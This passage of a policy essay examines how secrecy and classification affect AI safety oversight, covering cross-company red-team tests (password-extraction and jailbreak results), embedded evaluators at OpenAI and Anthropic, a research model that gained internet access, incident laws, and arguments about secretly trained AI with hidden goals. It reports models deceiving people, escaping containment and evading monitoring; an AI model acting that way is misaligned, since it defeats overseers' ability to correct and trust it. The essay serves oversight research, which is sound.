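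Classifying the findings would do more damage than classifying the request. AISI published its results on Astra on 28 September, during the dispute, so maintainers of open-source projects could learn that a model on public sale might try to deceive people like them. If the results had been an American secret that Britain had promised to protect, AISI would have needed permission to warn them. The weekly meetings about ChatGPT Agent would also have taken longer to arrange, because every engineer who worked on a repair would have had to hold a clearance and have a need to know.

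Classification does not have to exclude an ally, though. The United States and Britain share a great deal of secret intelligence, and Britain's first nuclear submarine, HMS Dreadnought, used an American reactor. A formal agreement to share classified test results might give AISI more reliable access than it had in September 2026. The two countries' institutes had agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly and share access to them, but companies could still refuse AISI access, and the White House could ask them to do so.

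## How AI companies share safety findings with outsiders and with one another

Almost everyone who checks AI companies' safety work needs the companies' agreement. AISI, for example, can test a model before release only if the developer agrees. Rival companies have tested each other's models, a non-profit has reviewed unpublished risk reports, and since October 2026 outside evaluators have had desks in a developer's offices. Companies also publish accounts of some accidents. They would share less in each of these ways if a government classified the work, but commercial secrecy already limits what they share.

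### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's models and published the results at the same time. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared them with four of its own models. Each company relaxed some safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. OpenAI's staff used Claude through Anthropic's developer API, so they could read its answers and reasoning but not examine how Anthropic had trained it.

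Some of the tests hid a password in a model's instructions and then tried to get the model to reveal it. Both Claude models and OpenAI's o3 scored perfectly on the easier version. In one failed password test, Opus 4 identified the trick and planned to reply with nothing, but gave away the password while explaining why. Claude did worse than o3 and o4-mini against jailbreaks. On questions likely to lead models to invent facts, Claude refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the time, while o3 and o4-mini answered more often but also invented facts more often.

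Anthropic found that o3 was the most robust of OpenAI's models, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more likely to help with misuse, for example by giving detailed instructions for making drugs.

OpenAI wrote that the weaknesses Anthropic found generally matched its own research priorities, so little of this seems to have surprised it. OpenAI may have learned more about its own tests from the exchange. In one jailbreak test, Claude did as well as o3 once OpenAI accounted for the automatic grader's mistakes. Anthropic's tests also covered subjects that OpenAI had not made a priority, such as whistleblowing.

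OpenAI warned readers against sweeping conclusions. Its staff had developed some of the trick conversations by attacking OpenAI's own models, then replayed them word for word to Claude, so Claude may have had other weaknesses that nobody looked for. Both companies tested models that were already on sale, so customers were exposed to any faults before the other company could find them. Anthropic withdrew the special access soon afterwards in a dispute over its terms of use, according to Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*.

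If the government classified two companies' unreleased models, the companies could still test each other's public ones. They could share classified tests or results only if both teams held clearances and an official agreed that each needed to know about the other's work. Customers would not see the classified results.

### Models that only employees use

The 2025 exchange left out the most advanced models, because companies use those themselves before they sell them. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues call this "internal deployment" in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a report for Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. The term means that a developer makes an AI system available only within its own organisation.

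A company has good commercial reasons to keep a strong model to itself for a while. The model can do some of the work of AI researchers, who are scarce and expensive, and so extend the company's lead. Stix and colleagues worry that a company might unknowingly set a model with hidden goals to work on its own successor. An internal model may also have fewer safeguards and wider permissions than the version customers later get, so outsiders can't judge it by studying the public one. In 2025, Stix and colleagues found no public evidence of whether companies checked such models carefully.

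This is compartmentalization without classification. Stix and colleagues propose tightening it by limiting access to each internal model to staff who need it, possibly with security clearances. In return, companies would tell cleared staff and relevant government agencies what the model can do and how they have tested it. A secret project could adopt this scheme almost unchanged, but under it a rival developer whose model had the same fault would not be told.

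Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) calls for outside evaluators with the same access as employees, because a test just before release would have come too late to prevent July's break-in at Hugging Face.

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates frontier models, ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted it. METR's staff could therefore examine four rival companies that do not normally have this access to one another.

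### METR's corrections to Anthropic's risk reports

METR also acts as a peer reviewer. In a risk report published in August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. The size of the speedup matters because models that help build their successors could improve faster than people can test them.

METR had also read the private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how it differed from the public version. The private report's central estimate of the speedup was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. Using numbers from the private report, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speedup of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers.

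METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The correction was numerically small and did not change the main conclusion, but nobody could have made it from the public report alone.

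METR had reviewed an earlier risk report, from February 2026, in much the same way. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the material METR saw, including five passages that the public version leaves out, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to change the public report broadly as the updated review described, and said it would publish again if the changes affected its opinion.

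In November METR published its own estimate of the speedup. Most of its team thought Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. A composite of benchmark scores gave a factor of 1.9, but the result ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on assumptions about how hard the tasks were, and METR thought most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well. The team therefore also relied on other evidence from inside Anthropic.

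Readers cannot check most of that evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers go faster. Brinsa reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

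That is a commercial reason, but it may also be a safety reason, since a faster race leaves everyone less time for testing. The redactions did less damage than they might have, because METR had the right to disclose that material had been redacted and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. By contrast, the operators at the invented gas plant did not know that a test report existed.

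A cleared reviewer could do this kind of work on a classified report, as the Skipjack panel did on a classified cipher. The reviewer's right to say that a redaction mattered would be harder to protect. An official might suppress a list of missing evidence because it could hint at what the evidence was, and readers would then see a confident conclusion without knowing how much evidence supported it.

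### Terms for evaluators inside the companies

METR based its November assessment on records and interviews, and did not request or receive a chance to try the unreleased models. Anthropic had meanwhile promised a METR team "employee-like access" in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which describes the aim as closing the gap between what evaluators and the company understand. The company gave six METR staff equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

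Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had made a similar promise in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with two of the OpenAI agreements.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
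| Team or duration | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and staff | A handful of models, selected tests and past records |
| Redactions | Anthropic can require some sensitive details to come out | OpenAI can request the removal of confidential information, including evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information |

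Boero (2026) emphasises in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports. OpenAI also leaves conclusions to the assessors, but it sets more conditions on how they reach the public. Under the strictest condition described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce's staff can study at least one model that only OpenAI uses, but they may not publish any results about it.

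Transluce will send its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can take disputes over access or redactions to that committee. People with the authority to correct a fault in an internal model would therefore learn of it, but researchers at other companies would not, even if their own models had the same fault.

OpenAI also wants assessors to let it fix problems before they publish, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). The researchers who found TETRA's flaws accepted a similar delay. Such a delay is reasonable for a weakness that criminals could use but harder to defend for a finding that is merely awkward, so its length should depend on the danger and have a fixed limit.

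Conversations with OpenAI staff are the most contentious subject. Apollo Research cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. The assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them but isn't on an approved list, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

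Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. She also complained that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

Apollo Research says that OpenAI narrowed its pilot, and researchers at Nightingale think those limits may prevent a definite finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). But Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain such limits publicly as an essential part of the agreement.

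In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but concludes that it falls short of Altman's promise. He also thinks Goodfire, whose main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, looks much like a contractor. METR is working at both companies, which might eventually allow a comparison, although its first assessment at OpenAI covers only one large training run.

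Embedded evaluation would probably adapt to classification better than the other channels. OpenAI already approves Transluce's staff, supplies their computers and reviews their reports before publication, and a government could give the same people security clearances. But an official who had never worked with the models might then decide what to redact, and the company could not overrule him even if it wanted to publish.

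### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI's rules about talking to evaluators followed a bitter dispute on the same subject. On 9 October 2026, the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the firings were related to safety concerns or speaking out.

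The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he had learned that the problem was how they communicated with METR, but he said that talking to METR was their job. In a letter, the three said they feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. Balesni had earlier helped write *AI Behind Closed Doors*, the report on the dangers of internal deployment.

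Outsiders cannot tell from these accounts which is right, and both could be partly true. A developer must be able to punish an employee who shares details that would help a thief or a rival, even if the recipient is a trusted evaluator. But a policy on sensitive information can cover almost everything a safety researcher knows. Staff who are unsure which conversations could get them fired will probably have fewer of them, whatever OpenAI intended.

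If the material had been classified, the researchers could have faced prosecution as well as dismissal, and might have been unable to explain their side to a reporter. Clear rules would have protected them better whether or not the material was classified. A classified project could name the evaluators its staff may speak to freely, which would give a safety researcher more certainty than Korbak seems to have had.

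### What companies must report after an accident

Three weeks before the dismissals, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, from 20 September to 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* explains that a research model had gained limited access to the internet. Frontier training now has no live internet connection, and OpenAI uses its strongest models to keep testing the containment. A central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Staff must also review a model before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release.

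A rival could use this account to check its own containment, much as nuclear operators use reports from one another's plants. But OpenAI decided what to include. State laws apply to some accidents at AI companies, but they cover less than one might expect.

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law counts four kinds of event:

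- Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, causes actual harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

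New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Fines for a first violation can reach $1 million.

California's definition covers near misses poorly. As far as is known, the escape that led to OpenAI's pause injured nobody, so the company would have had to report it only if the model had also deceived its developers and shown a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The US Navy's reactor programme, by contrast, collects reports of even trivial faults, which can reveal the cause of a larger fault before it happens. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the company's legal duties, may also define catastrophic risk differently from its own safety framework, so staff might treat an event as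 serious under one document and not the other.

Reports are also slow to reach the people who could use them. California exempts them from public records requests, and from 2027 the emergency office is to publish an anonymised summary once a year, so a rival with the same weakness might wait months for a vague description of it. Large developers must also send the office, but not the public, summaries of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models.

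The law protects safety staff who warn the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company about a catastrophic danger. It does not cover warnings to a private evaluator such as METR, so it might not have helped the three researchers at OpenAI. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, which could make outside evaluation less dependent on a company's goodwill.

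Classification would disrupt state reporting early. A developer cannot lawfully send classified details to a state emergency official who lacks a clearance, so it could report only that something had happened. A federal agency could receive the reports instead, but it would need to pass each lesson on to every developer with a similar system, which the Soviet ministries failed to do after Leningrad.

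### Antitrust law and safety talks between rivals

Companies could warn one another directly, but antitrust law makes their lawyers cautious. It forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict competition, and exchanges of sensitive business information can count as evidence of such an agreement. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slower development amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

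Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Altman said safety work need not wait for one. The US Chamber of Commerce later asked antitrust experts about the issue, and its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

Altman seems to be right about ordinary fault reports. The 2025 exchange of test results went ahead without a waiver, and a warning that a certain kind of containment is leaky does not restrict competition. The legal risk is greater when the remedy is to pause training. If OpenAI had asked its rivals in September to join it in pausing until all of them had checked for the same weakness, the request would have looked much more like the agreement that the subscribers allege.

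Some safety information is also commercially sensitive. How much AI is speeding up a company's research, for example, is important to anyone judging the danger, but it is also what a competitor would most like to know. METR's pilot with four companies suggests one solution, which is for each company to give its figures to the evaluator but not to the other companies.

A government could play the same role for classified findings. It could bring together cleared staff from each company, with an official present to keep the discussion to safety, and perhaps protect them from antitrust claims. Such a meeting might let engineers speak more frankly to their rivals than they can now. But researchers without clearances and the companies' customers would learn only what the official chose to release.

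## Proposals to build advanced AI in a secret government programme

A government that wanted more control over advanced AI could build the models itself or pay companies to build them in secret. People who propose this often cite the Manhattan Project. The US armed forces already run commercial models on classified networks, where outsiders cannot test them.

### Commercial models on military networks

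Anthropic's Claude was for a time one of the few language models approved for the Defense Department's classified networks. According to Fortune (2026), it gained access through a 2024 deal in which Palantir provided the secure software and Amazon Web Services the cloud computers. In July 2025 the department signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI for prototype military tools. Anthropic later refused to sign a follow-up deal for classified networks unless the deal banned domestic spying and autonomous weapons. The department labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and the two went to court.

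On 1 May 2026 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the War Department, announced that eight other companies would put their AI on its classified networks for "lawful operational use". The department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* gives usage figures for a military AI platform but no error rates. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved off Anthropic's models by September.

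Congress seems to know little more than the public about how anyone tests these systems. Senator Warren (2026) wrote to the defence secretary in July that the department had given lawmakers no meaningful details of its testing or safeguards, and asked how it compares the accuracy of different companies' models. The Office of Senator Warner (2026) complained in a letter that the department's January AI strategy did not address governance. Both senators are opposition Democrats, but the department could have answered most of their questions without revealing military secrets.

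### The request for fewer refusals

The best evidence about the contracts comes from a lawsuit under the Freedom of Information Act. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes more than 400 pages of records, many heavily redacted. The four companies that signed in 2025 agreed to brief the military on their models and to forecast the risks of future ones, and the military could brief them on its missions. An OpenAI contract of 27 February 2026 covers classified networks and has a section called "System Oversight", which officials blacked out entirely. The Intercept found no such section in the records on Google and xAI, but it was still waiting for those companies' classified-network contracts.

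The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* reports on a document describing "OpenAI Mission Models", which are designed for national security and have "minimal refusal rates". A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation within hours. OpenAI says that the Pentagon proposed the phrase about refusal rates in a draft, that OpenAI rejected it, and that the final contract leaves it out. Neither side gave The Intercept the final text. The February contract has the same heading on testing and refining these models, but officials redacted everything beneath it, so the public does not know what terms the two sides agreed on.

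The request is understandable, since the public version of ChatGPT won't help rank targets for an airstrike. But training a model to refuse less produces a different model, and outsiders' tests of the public version may not apply to it. The officers who rely on the new model need to know how it differs.

The model's users also need a way to report its mistakes. The February contract lets OpenAI place engineers with military units, so an officer who catches the model inventing facts could tell one of them. The engineer would then have to describe the error to colleagues who train the model, many of whom presumably lack clearances. She may be able to tell them only that the model made a mistake, without sharing the documents or the question that led to it.

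### Training on classified data

AI models on classified networks have so far been able to process secret documents but have not been trained on them. The Pentagon now plans to let companies train military versions of their models on classified data, according to an MIT Technology Review report summarised in Engadget's *Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models on classified military data*. The government would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a clearance. The Decoder reports that officials intend to try unclassified data first.

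Aalok Mehta, who once led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, pointed out that if the whole department used one such model, it could give staff information they are not cleared to see. Training a separate model for each compartment could prevent this, but each model would then have fewer users to notice its faults, and a fault found in one might never be reported to the people who run the others. An engineer investigating a model's wrong answer might also need to read the secret documents it had learned from.

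### The call for a Manhattan Project

These arrangements put commercial models to secret uses. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission made 32 recommendations to Congress, the first of which was to fund a much larger effort, a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI). MeriTalk reports that the commission defined AGI as a system at least as good as people across all cognitive domains. Axios (2025), which interviewed two of the commissioners, noted a broad appetite in both parties for outcompeting China and little for regulating AI.

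To speed up development, the commission recommended long-term government contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and top priority for their supplies. It did not recommend compartmentalization, and a large national project can do without most of it, as the Apollo programme did. But a programme meant to beat China to a technology with military uses would be under strong pressure to classify its work, and calling it a "Manhattan Project" may add to that pressure.

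### Knowledge that is secret from birth

Ordinary American classification rules would not cover everything in such a programme. A company that discovered a better training method with its own money could publish it, because the government would not have commissioned the work and would not own or control it.

A stricter law covers nuclear weapons. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, revised in 1954, all information about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons is "Restricted Data" unless officials have declassified it. Lawyers call such information "born secret". A physicist who has never seen a government document could in principle create a secret by writing down a calculation.

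Courts have never fully settled whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government persuaded a judge to stop the magazine The Progressive from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. Officials dropped the case after another publication printed similar information. The government has also applied the rule to private inventions. In 2001 the Department of Energy classified a laser method for enriching uranium that the Australian company Silex had developed.

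Congress could copy the rule for AI, for example by declaring secret any method of training models above a certain ability. This would address a gap, since companies make most of the discoveries, but it would also restrict safety researchers. A university scientist who found that a training method makes models deceptive would be holding a secret from the moment she wrote it down. She could not lawfully warn the companies using the method, or perhaps even keep her own notes.

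The scope of an AI secrecy law would also be harder to define than that of the nuclear law. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which few people have, and most physics is unrelated to bombs, whereas the same mathematics can train a customer-service chatbot and a military planning system. A narrow definition would miss many important methods, but broadening it would bring in much of computer science. The nuclear law became workable partly because officials declassified large amounts of reactor data in the 1950s so that a civil industry could grow. An AI law could exempt fault reports from the start, though somebody would still have to decide how much of a training method a report may describe.

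### Kokotajlo's argument against secret training

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts AI development, makes the best-known case against such secrecy in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He writes about a company that brings in the White House as a partner, but most of his reasoning applies equally to a government programme. He thinks there is a good chance that somebody will train AGI before 2030. He expects its makers, who fear a public backlash, faster rivals and being shut down, to hide it for months while they use it to build even better systems.

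Kokotajlo guessed in 2025 that companies typically had a new capability for three to nine months before they announced it. A RAND report gives an idea of what that delay means. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, cite a finding that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate:

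- A three-month lead is worth 2^(3/8), or about 1.3 times as much computing power.
- A nine-month lead is worth 2^(9/8), or about 2.2 times as much.

Outsiders who test the latest public model may therefore be studying a noticeably weaker model than its makers use. If AI speeds up research, the same delay before release will hide more progress.

**Few people see the evidence.** Kokotajlo expects only a few dozen people to be responsible for checking whether the newest systems can be trusted. He wants ten to a thousand times as much brainpower on the problem. If each reviewer independently had a 1 per cent chance of spotting a particular fault, the chance that all of them would miss it would be 74 per cent with 30 reviewers (0.99³⁰) and 5 per cent with 300 (0.99³⁰⁰). People with similar training tend to overlook the same things, so adding more of the same kind of expert would help less than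 this.

His premise is less true of companies than it was in 2025, since METR and other evaluators now work inside two of them. But a secret programme could refuse to admit evaluators without having to give a reason.

Kokotajlo expects company leaders and a few officials to decide which warnings to take seriously. He compares this to when Manhattan Project physicists worried that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. They did the calculations and correctly concluded that it would not. This shows that a small, secret group can get a momentous question right, but the physicists could use well-tested laws to put a limit on the reaction. Nobody has comparable laws that predict what goals a model will acquire in training.

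Kokotajlo concedes that under his proposals for openness, the same small group would still make the decisions, though after hearing from more people. Hearing from critics may not be enough, since the designers of the Chernobyl reactor received good advice and did not follow it. Public criticism can add pressure, because leaders who ignore a published warning will have to explain themselves if it proves correct.

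Dissent is risky in a secret programme. Kokotajlo argues that if the president is already a partner in the project, his first thought will be that a whistleblower is a traitor. Staff of a classified programme do have legal ways to complain. For example, an employee of an intelligence agency can take an urgent concern to its inspector general and then to the congressional intelligence committees. But the recipients would need enough technical knowledge to see that the complaint mattered, and the employee could not lawfully consult an outside expert first.

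Insiders sometimes succeed anyway, as Oppenheimer did over safety at Oak Ridge, when the army could not build a bomb without his laboratory. AI researchers have some of the same power today because they are scarce. They would lose much of it in the situation Kokotajlo describes, where AI does most of the research and the project needs few people.

He concludes from these premises that the most likely result is a superhuman AI whose makers wrongly believe it has the goals they intended. He distinguishes ordinary faults from faults that lead a system to stop people from noticing and correcting them. A single fault of the second kind could be catastrophic in a system with enough ability and access. He also gives rough probabilities for different outcomes, but they add up to only 95 per cent and include a category he never defines, so they are too flawed to rely on.

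How much secrecy reduces safety also depends on how hard faults are to detect. A few dozen competent people might be enough if reliable tests for hidden goals existed, while thousands of reviewers might all be fooled if no test could detect a system that was hiding its goals. Openness helps most when faults are detectable but hard to find, as seems true of those AISI and others have found so far.

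### The case for a secret programme

The main reason to want secrecy is to prevent theft. Suppose a careful developer is a year ahead of a careless one and plans to spend six months of that year on safety tests. If the careless developer steals the model, the lead is gone, and the careful one must either skip the tests or fall behind. Even a short conversation could give away a lot, because many valuable training methods are simple to explain. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that stolen methods could save an adversary years of work.

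Kokotajlo once found this kind of argument persuasive. He now thinks that rivals will race as hard as they can anyway, and that the Chinese government will find out what is happening whether or not the American public does. He notes that Stalin knew more about the Manhattan Project than Congress did, which is broadly right, although officials briefed a few congressional leaders in 1944. But Soviet spies also stole design information, and historians commonly estimate that this saved the Soviet Union a year or two. That is a reason to protect the details more carefully, even if the project's existence will get out.

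Kokotajlo would also keep the model's weights secret, but he would publish its abilities and a "safety case", a document that argues from evidence that the system is safe. Little of the published information would help a rival. His proposal to give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to internal models is much riskier. If one researcher in a thousand had bad intentions, at least ten such people could use a model that might find unknown flaws in software. Thieves can also try to copy a model by collecting its answers, one of the 44 ways to steal AI knowledge that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list.

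A secret programme could instead have a large cleared staff review its work. Physicists at the American nuclear weapons laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore, for example, review each other's warheads. A well-funded government project could hire hundreds of safety researchers and, unlike a company, would not have to ship a product to pay them.

Compartments could cancel much of the benefit, because fewer people would see each piece of evidence. If a programme divided 300 reviewers equally among ten compartments, only 30 of them could see any particular fault. On the same assumptions as before, the chance that everyone missed it would go back up from 5 to 74 per cent.

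Secrecy can also protect research that would alarm the public or an employer, as in Joseph and Poznansky's model of secret innovation, published in the journal International Organization. Some AI safety research fits this description. For example, researchers may have to deliberately create a deceptive model to learn how to detect one, and a company might fear bad publicity.

However, the model includes only costs to the agency's own staff. In the earlier example, a researcher in a secret agency ran a pilot that cost 1 and had a 0.2 chance of leading to a deployment worth 10. Suppose the deployment would also do harm worth 8 to people outside the agency. Ignoring political costs, the pilot is then worth 0.2 × (10 − 8) − 1 = −0.6 to everyone together, so the researcher should not run it. She still does, because neither she nor her manager counts the harm to outsiders. Publicity would have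 turned some of that harm into a political cost. The model's case for secrecy is therefore strongest for experiments whose risks stay inside the laboratory, which is hard to be sure of with a system that can break into computers.

### What protection costs

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set out five levels of protection for research methods, each designed to stop a more capable thief. Compartments become stricter at each level.

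| Level | Meant to stop | Compartments | Effect on daily work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | None | Slight |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Informal: teams share sensitive research only with those who need it | Slight |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Named compartments with access lists and separate nondisclosure agreements | Noticeable: no personal devices, and software that watches for unusual behaviour |
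| 4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | Separate encryption keys and few or no shared databases | Severe: limits on travel, remote work and publication, and searches at the exit |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the strongest states | Nobody works in more than one of the most sensitive compartments | Extreme: no remote work, and possibly housing on site |

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the problem with an imaginary researcher, Dr Chen, who chooses training data and needs to know how the efficiency of a secret training recipe depends on that data. In a company without compartments, a colleague carelessly pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, though Dr Chen asked about only one feature of it. At level 5, she could not work in both the recipe's compartment and her own. If the answer had to move between isolated networks, two people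 would have to carry it across on approved media, with checks before and after.

That delay may be acceptable when Chen knows what to ask. But suppose the recipe is harmless with most data and produces a deceptive model only when used with one kind. The recipe's designers don't know what data her team has chosen, and her team doesn't know the recipe. Neither group has a reason to ask about a danger that arises only when the two are combined, much as nobody at the invented gas plants could connect the filling rate with the valve.

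Several of the stricter rules would interfere with safety work in less obvious ways. At level 4, security staff plant slightly altered versions of documents, including training recipes, so that they can tell who leaked a copy. A safety reviewer who received an altered recipe could check one that nobody had run. Working copies of data also expire automatically, so important evidence might be gone before investigators knew they needed it. The same level requires security logs to be stored so that they can't be erased, and a project could store its training records that way too.

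Level 5 operational restrictions allow no exceptions, even when systems are down or a critical problem arises. They could keep out the only engineer who knows how to stop a failing system. Access to some methods might also require a clearance from a single country, with no routine sharing with foreign governments or staff. AISI could not then examine those methods, and an American project would lose many of the field's best researchers because they are not US citizens.

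Some security rules would help safety. From level 2 upwards, organisations protect whistleblowers. At level 4, people in powerful positions must take holidays and rotate their duties so that a stand-in can notice misconduct. The stand-in might well notice honest mistakes too.

Nobody has measured the net effect. The experts RAND consulted mostly agreed that the highest security levels have significant downsides, but disagreed about whether the protection justifies them. Only one of the twenty workshop participants had expertise in AI safety, and only one in AI research, so the group was better qualified to judge the protection than the downsides. An official told Vincent that 20 minutes of work with Claude at home accomplished as much as four hours on government systems, but that difference reflects missing features as well as security.

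An organisation can protect different assets at different levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of protecting a model's weights at level 4 and its research methods at level 2. The finished model would still be hard to steal, and Chen could ask her colleague about the methods. But a capable state could probably steal the methods and, with enough computing power, train its own model.

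### Reviewers who can see across compartments

If a programme needs strict compartments, it also needs people who can see into all of them. A team of cleared reviewers could read the training recipe, the data and the test results together. A similar review of nuclear weapons took place in 1990, when three cleared physicists led by Sidney Drell examined the safety of American warheads for a congressional committee and published an unclassified report that criticised some of the designs.

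Each extra reviewer with such wide access could also be a spy. The table uses the earlier assumption that each reviewer has a 1 per cent chance of spotting a fault, and a new assumption that each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a spy.

| Reviewers with full access | Chance that all miss the fault | Chance of at least one spy |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 74 per cent | 3 per cent |
| 100 | 37 per cent | 10 per cent |
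| 300 | 5 per cent | 26 per cent |

The true figures are unknown, but the example shows why security officers and safety researchers could reasonably disagree. If 30 more skilled reviewers, with more time and working models to test, each had a 5 per cent chance of finding the fault, they would all miss it only 21 per cent of the time, and the risk of a spy would be no greater. A programme should therefore improve its reviewers' access and skill before it adds many more of them.

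Reviewers also need more power than the outsiders who examine the Navy's reactors and can only advise. A secret AI programme could require the reviewers' signature before it puts a model into use or lets the model help train its successor. If the director could overrule them, requiring him to explain his reasons to Congress in writing would at least make it harder to ignore a warning quietly.

The programme would also need a way to report faults found between reviews. One cleared office could receive reports from every compartment and from the military units that use the models, then pass on each lesson without revealing the secret work behind it. Its staff would have to understand the technology, unlike the production planner who filed the report from North.

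None of this gives the public a say. A commenter on *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* argues that openness might not either, because whoever decides a superhuman system's goals will hold the power even if everyone else is watching. This worry is serious, but it is mainly about who controls a system that works. Reviewers can still help prevent accidents, even where they have no influence over how the government uses the system.

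### Publishing safety methods and withholding the rest

A programme could also publish its methods for making AI safe while keeping secret its methods for making AI more capable. Other developers could then use the safety methods, and academics could look for mistakes in them. This would work well for some methods, such as a better way to isolate a model from the internet, which reveals almost nothing about how to train one.

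The line between safety and capability research is much less clear for training methods. In "reinforcement learning from human feedback", people compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to give more of the kind people prefer. Safety researchers helped develop the technique to make AI do what people want. In 2022 OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of an ordinary model more than a hundred times its size. The technique later helped make ChatGPT a commercial success. An official sorting papers into "safety" and "capability" could reasonably have put it in either category.

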